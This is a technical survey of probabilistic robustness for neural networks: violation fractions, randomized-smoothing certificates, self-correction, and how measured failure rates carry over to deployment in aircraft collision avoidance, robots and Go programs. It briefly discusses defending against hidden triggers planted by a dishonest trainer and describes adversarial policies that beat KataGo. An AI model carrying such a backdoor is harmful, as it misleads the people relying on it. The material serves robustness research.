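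The new objective may not be responsible for the better clean accuracy. The PRBench researchers also built a variant of adversarial training that searches for the change that most alters the network's output probabilities. It reached 87.55% accuracy on unchanged images and 44.77% robust accuracy, and 99.63% of random changes were harmless. It took about a sixth as long as AT-PR.

Width is also a poor guide to volume in many dimensions. In the average-change example with 784 inputs, the largest cube containing only violating inputs fills about 10⁻⁴⁷² of the region, while all violating inputs together fill about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so almost all of them lie outside the widest neighbourhood the search could find.

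### A lower fraction with weaker worst-case robustness

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) changes both how the attacked images are made and how much each one counts in training. The search raises the loss while penalizing distance from the original image, and adds random noise at every step. It therefore produces a random sample of nearby images with high loss, instead of looking only for the worst one. Each image is then weighted in proportion to exp(−β · loss), so images with higher loss count for less.

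On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the method lowered the violation fraction compared with ordinary adversarial training, from 4.74% to 4.47% for noise of scale 0.1 and from 22.97% to 19.38% for noise of scale 0.2. Accuracy on unchanged images was about the same, at 82%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 labels, the violation fraction at scale 0.2 fell from 53.10% to 40.22%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 22.48% to 17.50%. So a network can have a lower violation fraction than another and still be considerably easier to attack.

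The researchers attribute the weaker worst-case results to the weights, which stop the network from concentrating on extreme images, but their ablation suggests a different cause. Without the weights, accuracy under PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 32.15%, slightly lower than with them. Adding the weights to ordinary adversarial training left accuracy under PGD practically unchanged, at 45.81%.

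This makes sense because the weights have little effect. In theory, β should equal the constant that controls how strongly the search favours high loss. The weights would then cancel that preference, and with enough samples per image the method would amount to training on random noise. To avoid losing the hard examples, the researchers use a much smaller β, such as 0.001. At that value, an image with a loss of 5 counts only 0.5% less than one with a loss of zero. The drop in accuracy under attack must therefore come mainly from the new way of producing attacked images.

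## Can a violation fraction be turned into a worst-case guarantee?

After noise training, a ResNet-18 kept the same labels under more than 99% of random changes to its input images, yet an attack could change every label. This resistance to random changes becomes far more useful if the system makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters which noisy copies are likely, so it cannot change the result when a large majority of copies receive the same label.

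This technique is called randomized smoothing. Other researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest distance that a vote under Gaussian noise can certify.

### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input number, and let p be the share of noisy copies of an image x that get the winning label. The remaining share, 1 − p, is the violation fraction around x under Gaussian noise. If there are only two labels, the vote has the same winner for every image within a straight-line distance of

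R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof looks for the network whose vote would be easiest to overturn:

1. An attacker changes x by a step of length r. The cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and moves by r.
2. The network gives the losing label to a share 1 − p of the original cloud. The attacker gains most if these errors lie where the move raises the density of copies by the largest factor.
3. That factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the step, and it rises with that distance. The most vulnerable network therefore gives the losing label to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the step. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this exact.
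4. For the errors to have a share of 1 − p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The step brings the cloud closer to it by r, so the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. This is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A step of length 0.5 could reduce the winner's share to 91% at worst, and a step of length 1 to 63%. The formula is the same as in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, but here it gives the minimum distance an input must move before the vote's winner can change, instead of a maximum distance to the network's nearest error.

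The proof makes no assumption about the network's size or design. When the boundary is flat, the certified radius equals the exact distance to the nearest violation. In the average-change example with 784 inputs, the nearest violation is 14e away. Noise of 7e gives the average a standard deviation of 0.25e, so the limit of 0.5e is two standard deviations away and the vote share is 97.7%. The certified radius is then 7e × 2 = 14e.

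For more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues prove a version that uses the runner-up's share q as well:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If the winner gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, noise of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.38. Treating all the other labels as a single label would give only 0.13. Their program does this because it is simpler and makes little difference when the winner gets nearly all the votes.

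### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The certificate does not guarantee the original network's answer to any single image. That network may have violating inputs well within the radius, and may even mislabel x itself. An engineer who certifies the vote but deploys the original network to save time has no guarantee.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on that label's share with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the program reports the radius. Otherwise it abstains. On average, up to ten in 10,000 images can therefore receive a wrong certificate.

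A certificate also doesn't show that the winning label is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is both correct and certified at a given radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks.

The vote used in practice can also fail to produce an answer. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues could classify an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but their program abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who cannot change the winner may still push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain.

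### The sample budget limits the radius

Even if all N noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p stays below 1. At 99.9% confidence, N draws without a violation limit the violation fraction to about 6.9/N, by the same reasoning that gives 3/N at 95%. With 100,000 copies, this limit is 0.007% and the largest radius is about 3.8σ. The largest radius is 2.5σ with a thousand copies and still only 4.8σ with ten million.

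In the average-change example, noise of 2e would put the limit seven standard deviations away. The true vote share would again imply a radius of 14e, but 100,000 copies could certify at most 7.6e. Larger noise solves the problem here because the boundary is flat and the noise doesn't make the network less accurate.

The limit appears in published results as a sudden drop in certified accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares several versions of smoothing on handwritten digits. At noise of 0.25, the best version has a certified accuracy of 96.9% at radius 0.75, but every version has 0% at radius 1. This is consistent with a budget of 10,000 noisy copies, which would limit the certified radius to 0.8, so the drop does not mean that the digits become easy to attack between the two radii.

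Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results probably contains a misprint. It lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for noise of 0.5, but with 100,000 copies the limit for that noise is a radius of 1.9. The result presumably comes from their network with noise of 1.

### What certification costs

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The table shows ImageNet results for smoothing with a ResNet-50 and for LipNeXt, a 2026 network that needs no vote.

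| Method | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, noise 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing, noise 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing, noise 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% | 100,100 |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, trained for larger radii | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

These changes are small. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each, or a single pixel by the full range. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph, and they certified only 500.

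*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building the network from layers that never increase the straight-line distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for that distance, so the gap between its label scores gives a certified radius after a single run. This certificate covers the network itself and has no sampling error. The largest version has two billion weights, yet at radius 1 its certified accuracy is about 15 points below what smoothing achieved in 2019 with a far smaller network. LipNeXt does better on CIFAR-10. With extra computer-generated training images, it classifies 92.7% of unchanged images correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, but only 55.8% at radius 0.42.

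Other recent work keeps the vote and tries to make it more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. One approach uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to clean each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Extra denoising steps added randomness and lowered accuracy on unchanged images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, though its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

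*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It also reports much higher certified accuracy, such as 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 (measured as the sum of the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the calculation treats the network as linear near each image, so these figures are comparable with ordinary certificates only if the approximation error has a proven limit.

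### High dimensions and other distances

The formula for R does not contain the input dimension n, so whether smoothing gets worse in high dimensions depends on the distance measure and on how much noise the network can tolerate.

Suppose each of an input's n numbers can change by up to a fixed limit, as in most of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The box of all such changes fits inside a ball of radius R only if the limit is at most R/√n. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of 0.003 per number, which is less than one brightness step. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that other kinds of noise share this weakness with Gaussian noise. For a broad class of noise that is independent for each number, the largest limit that can be certified falls at least as fast as 1/√n.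 For uniform noise in a box, it falls as 1/n.

This also helps explain why noise training gave no worst-case robustness. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.018 per number. If Gaussian noise of that size were harmless 99% of the time, a vote would have a certified radius of about 0.04, but the attacks could make changes of length 1.7.

For straight-line distance, one published upper bound on the certified radius does not shrink as the input dimension n grows, if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ. The bound is 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. That radius grows as σ√n, so the bound is about 5σ for any n. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound but describes it as shrinking with 1/√n, which makes the evidence look more discouraging than it is.

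Cohen and colleagues argue that the noise level σ can grow with image resolution, because the contents of a larger image remain recognisable under stronger noise. But if a label occupies only a small region, such as a ball of fixed radius, σ must shrink as the dimension grows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) considers such a ball in 30 dimensions. If its radius is 1, the label loses the vote even at the centre once σ exceeds 0.184, because more than half of the noisy copies then land outside. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this happens at about 0.018. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius one could then certify at the centre is about 0.07, although the nearest input with another label is at a distance of 1. Smoothing shrinks such regions, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work showing that this makes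 accuracy uneven across classes.

### Most inputs, with no violation nearby

Another kind of guarantee leaves the network as it is and uses probability only for the choice of image. It requires that

Pr[ no violating input lies within distance ρ of X ] ≥ 1 − τ,

where X is a random image and τ is a small tolerance. The attacker can choose any change up to ρ, but not the image. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives an earlier guarantee in which both the image and the change are random, which says much less about attacks.

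Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, provide the attack-resistant kind for images on which the network is confident, meaning that it assigns a high probability to its chosen label. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of random images.
2. For each image, record the network's confidence and run a local check that measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label.
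3. For each confidence level κ, find the smallest distance among all the sampled images with confidence of at least κ. Call it ρ.
4. Conclude that few of the other images with confidence of at least κ have a violating input closer than ρ.

The fourth step works because the sample is very likely to be an ε-net, a set of points that includes at least one member of every sufficiently probable group. Here, each group consists of the images with confidence at least κ and distance below ρ, for some κ and ρ. If more than one in 10,000 images belonged to such a group, the sample would almost certainly include one of them. The argument uses only each image's confidence and distance, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

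Blohm and colleagues calculate that 989,534 images are enough to cover all these groups at once with 99% confidence. For one pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance, about 46,000 draws with no violations would be enough. The guarantee is then that fewer than 1% of the images at or above each confidence level have a violation nearby, provided that at least 1% of all images reach that level. It therefore gives no specific bound for the very highest confidence levels, which too few images reach.

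The meaning of the result depends on the local check. The run with 989,534 images used PGD, which can miss violations. It therefore shows that PGD would rarely find a violation within ρ, but violations could still be common. A formal verifier gives a proven distance but takes much longer, so Blohm and colleagues used it with only 31,635 images and a tolerance of 5%. Even so, each run took about four hours on a handwritten-digit network with 1.7 million weights.

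They tested the guarantees on new images in 230 runs with 40 networks. The guarantees were breached in 19 runs (8%), although the method should fail at most 1% of the time. The small number of high-confidence test images may explain some of the breaches. Only about 100 of the 10,000 test images reach the highest confidence level covered, so two failures among them would exceed a 1% limit. Another likely cause is that the sampled images were noisy copies of a limited set of photographs rather than independent draws from the distribution that the new images come from.

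Blohm and colleagues prove how much such a mismatch can matter. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the sampled distribution and the real one. The limit on the share of vulnerable images then rises from 0.0001/0.01 to

(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ).

With Λ at 0.1%, the limit rises from 1% to 12%. With Λ at 0.5%, it exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. The actual share may rise less than this, but we can't rule out a rise this large from the sample.

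Even with perfect sampling, up to 1% of the confident images may have violations nearby, and the guarantee does not identify them. An attacker who can choose the starting image can search for these. The network may also mislabel a protected image, since the check only tests whether the label changes.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, combine this kind of guarantee with smoothing to save computation. They replace the full certificate with a quick check, such as whether the network's confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a small collection of images so that, on average, at most 5% of future images are both attacked successfully and approved. To allow for an attack, they can tighten the target by the same shift as in the smoothing formula. With noise of 0.5 and attacks of length 0.14, the estimated error rate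 on noisy copies must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%.

On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70% of images at that radius, and the quick check approved 56%. The quick check took one run, plus 50 for the vote that chooses the label. Running the full certificate only on images that the quick check rejected raised the share to 72% and took an average of 829 runs. But the 5% limit is an average over many images and many possible calibration sets, so a particular class of images can have a much higher error rate. The quick check also doesn't provide the full certificate's assurance about each individual image.

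### Correcting a program that is mostly right

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs is enough to get the right answer on every input, with no limit on distance. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains this method, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed, with a program that should compute the remainder when x is divided by R but is wrong on a fifth of all inputs. To correct its answer for x:

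1. Pick a random number x₁ from a large range whose size is a multiple of R, and let x₂ be x − x₁, wrapping around at the ends of the range.
2. Run the program on x₁ and x₂, add the two answers and subtract R if the sum is R or more.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and return the most common result.

x₁ and x₂ are each uniformly random, even though they always add up to x. The program has a one-in-five chance of being wrong on each, so a single attempt fails at most two fifths of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 700 attempts bring the chance of a wrong final answer below one in a million. If the program were wrong on only 1% of inputs, nine attempts would be enough. These bounds hold for every x, including those for which the program always gives the wrong answer.

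The method needs an equation that connects the answer for x to the answers for random inputs. Here, the equation gives the remainder of a sum from the remainders of its parts. Functions with such an equation are called random self-reducible. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, cite Lipton's proof that polynomials over a finite field have this property. For a polynomial of degree d, one can compute the value at x from the values at d + 1 points on a random line through x. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994), in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, note that all the self-correcting methods known at the time relied on some form of random self-reducibility.

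Erata and colleagues built a program that automatically searches for these equations, and it found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One was the sigmoid, which many neural networks apply inside their neurons. But having an equation for the sigmoid does not give us one for a network containing thousands of sigmoids. The equation also has to hold for the correct answers, not the network's answers.

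*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to hidden triggers. Smoothing cannot stop a dishonest trainer who makes the network wrong throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen image, because nearly all the noisy copies of that image then get the wrong label. Self-correction avoids this by querying random inputs from the whole distribution, where most answers are right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can work when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They also prove that no such defence can work for every distribution of data. Nobody knows an equation that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of random others.

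## How does a violation fraction translate into failures in use?

Most deployed networks run without a vote or a self-correcting procedure, so they fail on every violating input they receive. How often they fail depends on both the violation fraction F and the inputs they receive. In the simplest case, those inputs are independent draws from the distribution engineers used to measure F.

### Repeated independent uses

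A single use avoids a violation with probability 1 − F, so the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

When NF is small, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is close to NF. With F = 10⁻⁶, that chance is 9.5% over 100,000 uses and 63% over a million. Over a billion uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000. A controller that runs its network once a second reaches a million uses in less than 12 days, and a fleet of a thousand such controllers reaches a billion in the same time.

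A test without violations gives little assurance about an equally long period of use. If a million random inputs produce no violation, F could still be as high as about 3 in a million, and a network with that F has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next million uses. To keep the chance of a failure over a million uses below 1%, F has to be about 10⁻⁸ or less, and showing that takes about 300 million random inputs without a violation.

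### Inputs from a different distribution

Suppose no input is more than K times as likely in use as it was in the measurement. (For continuous inputs, this compares the two probability densities.) Every part of the violating area is then at most K times as probable as before, so

failure probability in use ≤ K·F.

The failure probability reaches this limit if all the violating inputs lie where the ratio is K, and it is zero if none of them occur in use.

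Say an engineer measures F with each of n inputs spread evenly over its full range, but real inputs are spread evenly over the middle 90% of each range. The real inputs fill 0.9ⁿ of the original region, so K is 1/0.9ⁿ. With five inputs, K is about 1.7, and a measured fraction of one in a million becomes at most 1.7 in a million among real inputs.

With 784 inputs, K is about 7 × 10³⁵, which makes the bound useless for any violation fraction that plain sampling could establish. A better proof would not fix this. A uniform draw puts about 78 of the 784 numbers outside the middle 90% of their ranges, and the chance that it puts none there is about 10⁻³⁶, so the test would almost never include the kind of input the system receives in use. A network could fail on every real input and still have a violation fraction of only 10⁻³⁶.

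K is infinite for the drifting camera exposure, because independent noise has probability zero of changing every pixel by the same amount. It is also infinite for an opponent who always picks a violating input.

When surprises are rare, Λ, the largest difference in any event's probability, is again a better measure of the mismatch. The failure probability in use is at most F + Λ. If one use in a thousand comes from a situation that the test never covered, K can be infinite, but Λ is at most 0.1%. With a measured fraction of 10⁻⁶, the bound on the failure probability is then slightly above 0.1%, which is about a thousand times the measured fraction. In the five-input example, K gives a much better bound than Λ, which is 41% because 41% of the region that the engineer measured never occurs in use.

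### What the ACAS Xu counts measure

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so K can stay moderate, but their violation fractions are still hard to convert into failure rates.

In the system that *Reluplex* (2017) describes, each of the 45 networks takes the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs.

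When the intruder is distant and much slower than the system's own aircraft, Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest (worst) score of the five options. A network that violates the property therefore recommends a turn, probably an unnecessary one.

Marzari and colleagues list 34 of the 45 networks as violating Property 2, although one of them, network 3_3, satisfies it. For network 2_7, they put the violating share of the property's input box between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. The true share is probably near the lower end. Boetius and colleagues list exact shares for three other networks, 1.43% for 4_3, 0.15% for 4_9 and 2.20% for 5_8, and each is less than a quarter of a percentage point above the lower end of the corresponding interval. An earlier tool took between four and a half and twelve hours to compute each exact share.

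Marzari and colleagues suggest that such a share can be used to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. That is correct for inputs drawn uniformly from the box, but encounters between aircraft are not uniformly distributed. A violation of network 2_7 in this box can occur only while the intruder is distant and slow, and while the previous advice and the vertical timing select that network. The count doesn't measure how often this happens. Within the box, some speeds and headings will also be more common than others in real encounters. If parts of the box are up to ten times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the violating share in use could be anywhere from zero to 52%.

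An engineer who knows the real distribution of inputs can use it directly to bound the probability of a violation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. Like Boetius and colleagues, they split the input space into boxes, but they first take random samples to find roughly where the violations begin. They then split along that boundary, so that boxes containing only violations, or none, can be large. If the input variables are independent, the probability that an input falls in a box is the product of the probabilities that each variable falls within its range.

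For network 3_1, Li and colleagues find a violation probability between 2.8% and 7.7% under their Gaussian distribution, while the interval for uniform inputs is 1.6% to 5.0%. The two intervals overlap for all seven networks that both groups report on, so the results do not show how much the distribution matters. There is also some doubt about which property Li and colleagues tested. They describe a violation as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, which would make it the network's advice. But that is presumably the normal advice for a distant, slow intruder, so violations would be common under this description. Their low violation probabilities fit the original property better.

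If new traffic data change the input distribution, an engineer can keep the same boxes, recalculate their probabilities and add them up again without running the network, although the undecided boxes may then hold a larger share of the probability. The approach becomes much less precise as the number of inputs grows. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between Li and colleagues' lower and upper bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

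### Successive inputs on one flight

Even the right distribution of inputs at a single moment is not enough to determine the failure rate per flight, because an aircraft's situation changes little from one moment to the next. Suppose a flight supplies 100 successive inputs, each with a 2.35% chance of being a violation. The expected number of violations per flight is 2.35 whether or not the inputs are related, but the share of flights with at least one violation depends heavily on how strongly they are related.

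| How long each situation lasts | Flights with a violation | Average violating inputs on those flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input | 91% | 2.6 |
| 10 inputs | 21% | 11 |
| The whole flight | 2.35% | 100 |

If each of N inputs has a probability F of being a violation, the chance of at least one violation is no lower than F and no higher than NF, however the inputs depend on each other. If they are independent, the chance is between these limits.

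Strong dependence makes affected flights rarer but can make each one worse. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second. If the network runs once a second, a single wrong strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees, while 100 in a row would change it by 300.

The advice also affects the next input. A turn changes the angle to the intruder, and the system takes the previous advice into account, so it can also switch to a different network. The turn may take the aircraft out of the violating area at once or keep it there. The distribution of inputs in use therefore depends partly on the network, so an engineer who retrains the network may have to measure that distribution again.

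Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks checks isolated answers, although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. They instead analysed an approximation of whole encounters, grouping similar states and working backwards to find which ones can lead to a collision. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Such collisions and violations of property 2 can each occur without the other.

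The formula for repeated uses does work for whole encounters, if the encounters are independent. *Reluplex* mentions earlier certification work that tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network with no failures in that many encounters would have a failure rate of at most 2 per million encounters, with 95% confidence, provided the simulated encounters resembled real ones. *Reluplex* correctly notes that such tests cannot prove the absence of faulty behaviour, but a bound per encounter is much closer to what an operator needs to know than the violating share of the input box.

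### Collisions near violating inputs

Corsi and colleagues compared violation fractions with actual failures by running trained agents in simulation. In the simpler of their two tasks, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target without moving into an obstacle. Formal verification found violations in 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs examined. Each agent had taken about 120,000 actions in ordinary tests. If the inputs for those actions had been drawn uniformly from the same region, each agent would have been expected to collide 60 to 108 times, but none collided.

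Some of those actions must have taken place away from any obstacle, where no collision was possible. But even if only a tenth of them took place next to an obstacle, the chance of no collision would be at most about 1 in 400. So the agents' usual paths must mostly avoid the violating inputs. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents near violating inputs, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs.

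The other task was to steer a simulated robot using 15 distance readings and the position of a target. Five networks each collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near their own violating inputs. When the other four networks started near the first network's violating inputs, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, so these starting points were not simply difficult places. Machines in a fleet that run the same network share its violating inputs, so a situation that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too.

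The violation fraction did not reliably predict collisions. Among the five networks, those with the smallest and largest fractions, 0.8% and 2.8%, collided at similar rates near their violating inputs, 19% and 21%. A network with a fraction of 1.4% had the highest rate, 23%. Among four networks trained with a different algorithm, larger fractions did go with more collisions near violating inputs, from 12% of runs at a fraction of 1.0% to 34% at 6.5%. In ordinary runs, all nine networks collided about 1% or 2% of the time.

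Changing where runs start could therefore matter more than a moderate difference in the violation fraction. Suppose a robot collides in 1% of ordinary runs and in 20% of runs that start near its violating inputs. If a new building layout causes a tenth of its runs to start there, its overall collision rate rises to about 3%, even though its network and violation fraction have not changed.

### Noise of unknown shape

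Engineers often know roughly how large a disturbance can get but not how it is distributed. Wang, Webb and Rainforth, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2021), recommend using a distribution that gives some probability to every change of concern rather than trying to model the real noise exactly. Their results favour training on stronger noise than the network is likely to encounter.

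On CIFAR-10, a network trained on uniform noise of about 8/255 of the pixel range classified 92.4% of test images correctly under that noise, but only 76.0% under noise about three times as strong. A network trained on the stronger noise scored 88.1% under the weaker noise and 89.9% under the stronger. Training on too little noise therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, while training on too much lowered it by about four. The density-ratio bound could not have predicted that the second loss would be so small, because K for a switch from the stronger noise to the weaker is more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

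Wang, Webb and Rainforth conclude that one does not need to know the exact noise in advance. But their tests used noise with no pattern across the image, whereas real disturbances such as blur or changing light affect neighbouring pixels together.

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a network's lowest score across a set of permitted noise distributions. To estimate it, they search for a harmful distribution:

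1. Keep the classifier fixed. A small second network outputs the settings of a mixture of several Gaussians, which can depend on the image, its label, both or neither.
2. Draw a coarse pattern of changes from this mixture.
3. Enlarge the pattern smoothly to the size of the image, and limit every change to the permitted size.
4. Run the classifier on the changed image, and adjust the second network to reduce the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label.
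5. After 50 passes through the training images, draw new changes for the test images and count how many leave the label correct.

The table gives failure rates for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly when unchanged. The first three columns of results give the share of random changes that cause an error, and the last gives the share of images on which a 10-step PGD attack succeeds.

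| Largest change | Uniform noise | Fitted noise, same for all images | Fitted noise, depends on label | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.29% | 2.49% | 4.43% | 65.09% |
| 8/255 | 0.70% | 8.90% | 13.49% | 93.67% |
| 16/255 | 2.74% | 26.75% | 35.12% | 99.95% |

Fitted noise that depends on the label causes 13 to 19 times as many errors as uniform noise of the same maximum size. Wang and colleagues also tested fitted noise that depends on both the image and the label, using twelve combinations of network and image collection at 16/255. It caused 2.6 to 10.5 times as many errors as uniform noise.

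The smooth enlargement in the third step probably explains much of the difference. It makes neighbouring pixels change together, so their effects do not cancel out as the effects of independent changes do. Real disturbances often change neighbouring pixels together too, so the higher failure rates are relevant even without an attacker.

The fitted rates are higher than those for fixed noise, but they are not upper limits. Distributions that may depend on the image include those that are the same for every image, so the worst of them must be at least as harmful. At 16/255, however, the search found an error rate of only 15.83% for noise that depends on the image, compared with 26.75% for noise that does not. With both the image and the label available, it found 23.73%, compared with 35.12% for the label alone. The search must therefore have missed worse distributions, and these figures contradict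 Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives more cautious estimates.

The main results come from the version that depends on both the image and the label, so for this network they understate the worst error rate within the permitted set by at least 11 percentage points. Real noise could also lie outside that set, for example if it has fine detail that a smoothly enlarged pattern cannot reproduce. An engineer can use the method to show that a network is fragile under plausible noise, but setting an upper limit on failures still requires a bound on K or Λ, or a proof that covers every permitted change.

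## What do measured failure rates say about game-playing systems and language models?

No useful bound on K or Λ exists when an opponent chooses the inputs. In the board game Go, for example, the input is a board position, and the opponent makes half of the moves that lead to it. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but anyone can look for a way to beat them.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Without search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

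### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat KataGo:

1. Freeze KataGo, and give the second network random weights.
2. Let the two play each other. When the second network plans ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It has no access to KataGo's weights or gradients.
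3. Train the second network only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and then let KataGo search more.

The first opponent learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, this opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

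This opponent loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. The violating inputs are therefore a broad class of positions that a person can learn to reach, but KataGo's training had not prepared it for them. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

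In December 2022 KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The other used a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's architecture caused the vulnerability. The table combines results from both papers.

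| Defence | Opponent | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First ring opponent | 10 million | 72% |
| Rule on passing | First ring opponent | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | First ring opponent | 32 | 0% |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | Same opponent, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New opponent with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
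| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same new opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 78% |

The 0% comes from 50 games, so with 95% confidence that opponent would win at most 6% of games in the long run. After retraining against the defended program, the opponent won 47% of games, even though KataGo was searching more than 100 times as much. Both figures are correct, but they are failure rates under different distributions of positions, and the second distribution comes from the retrained opponent.

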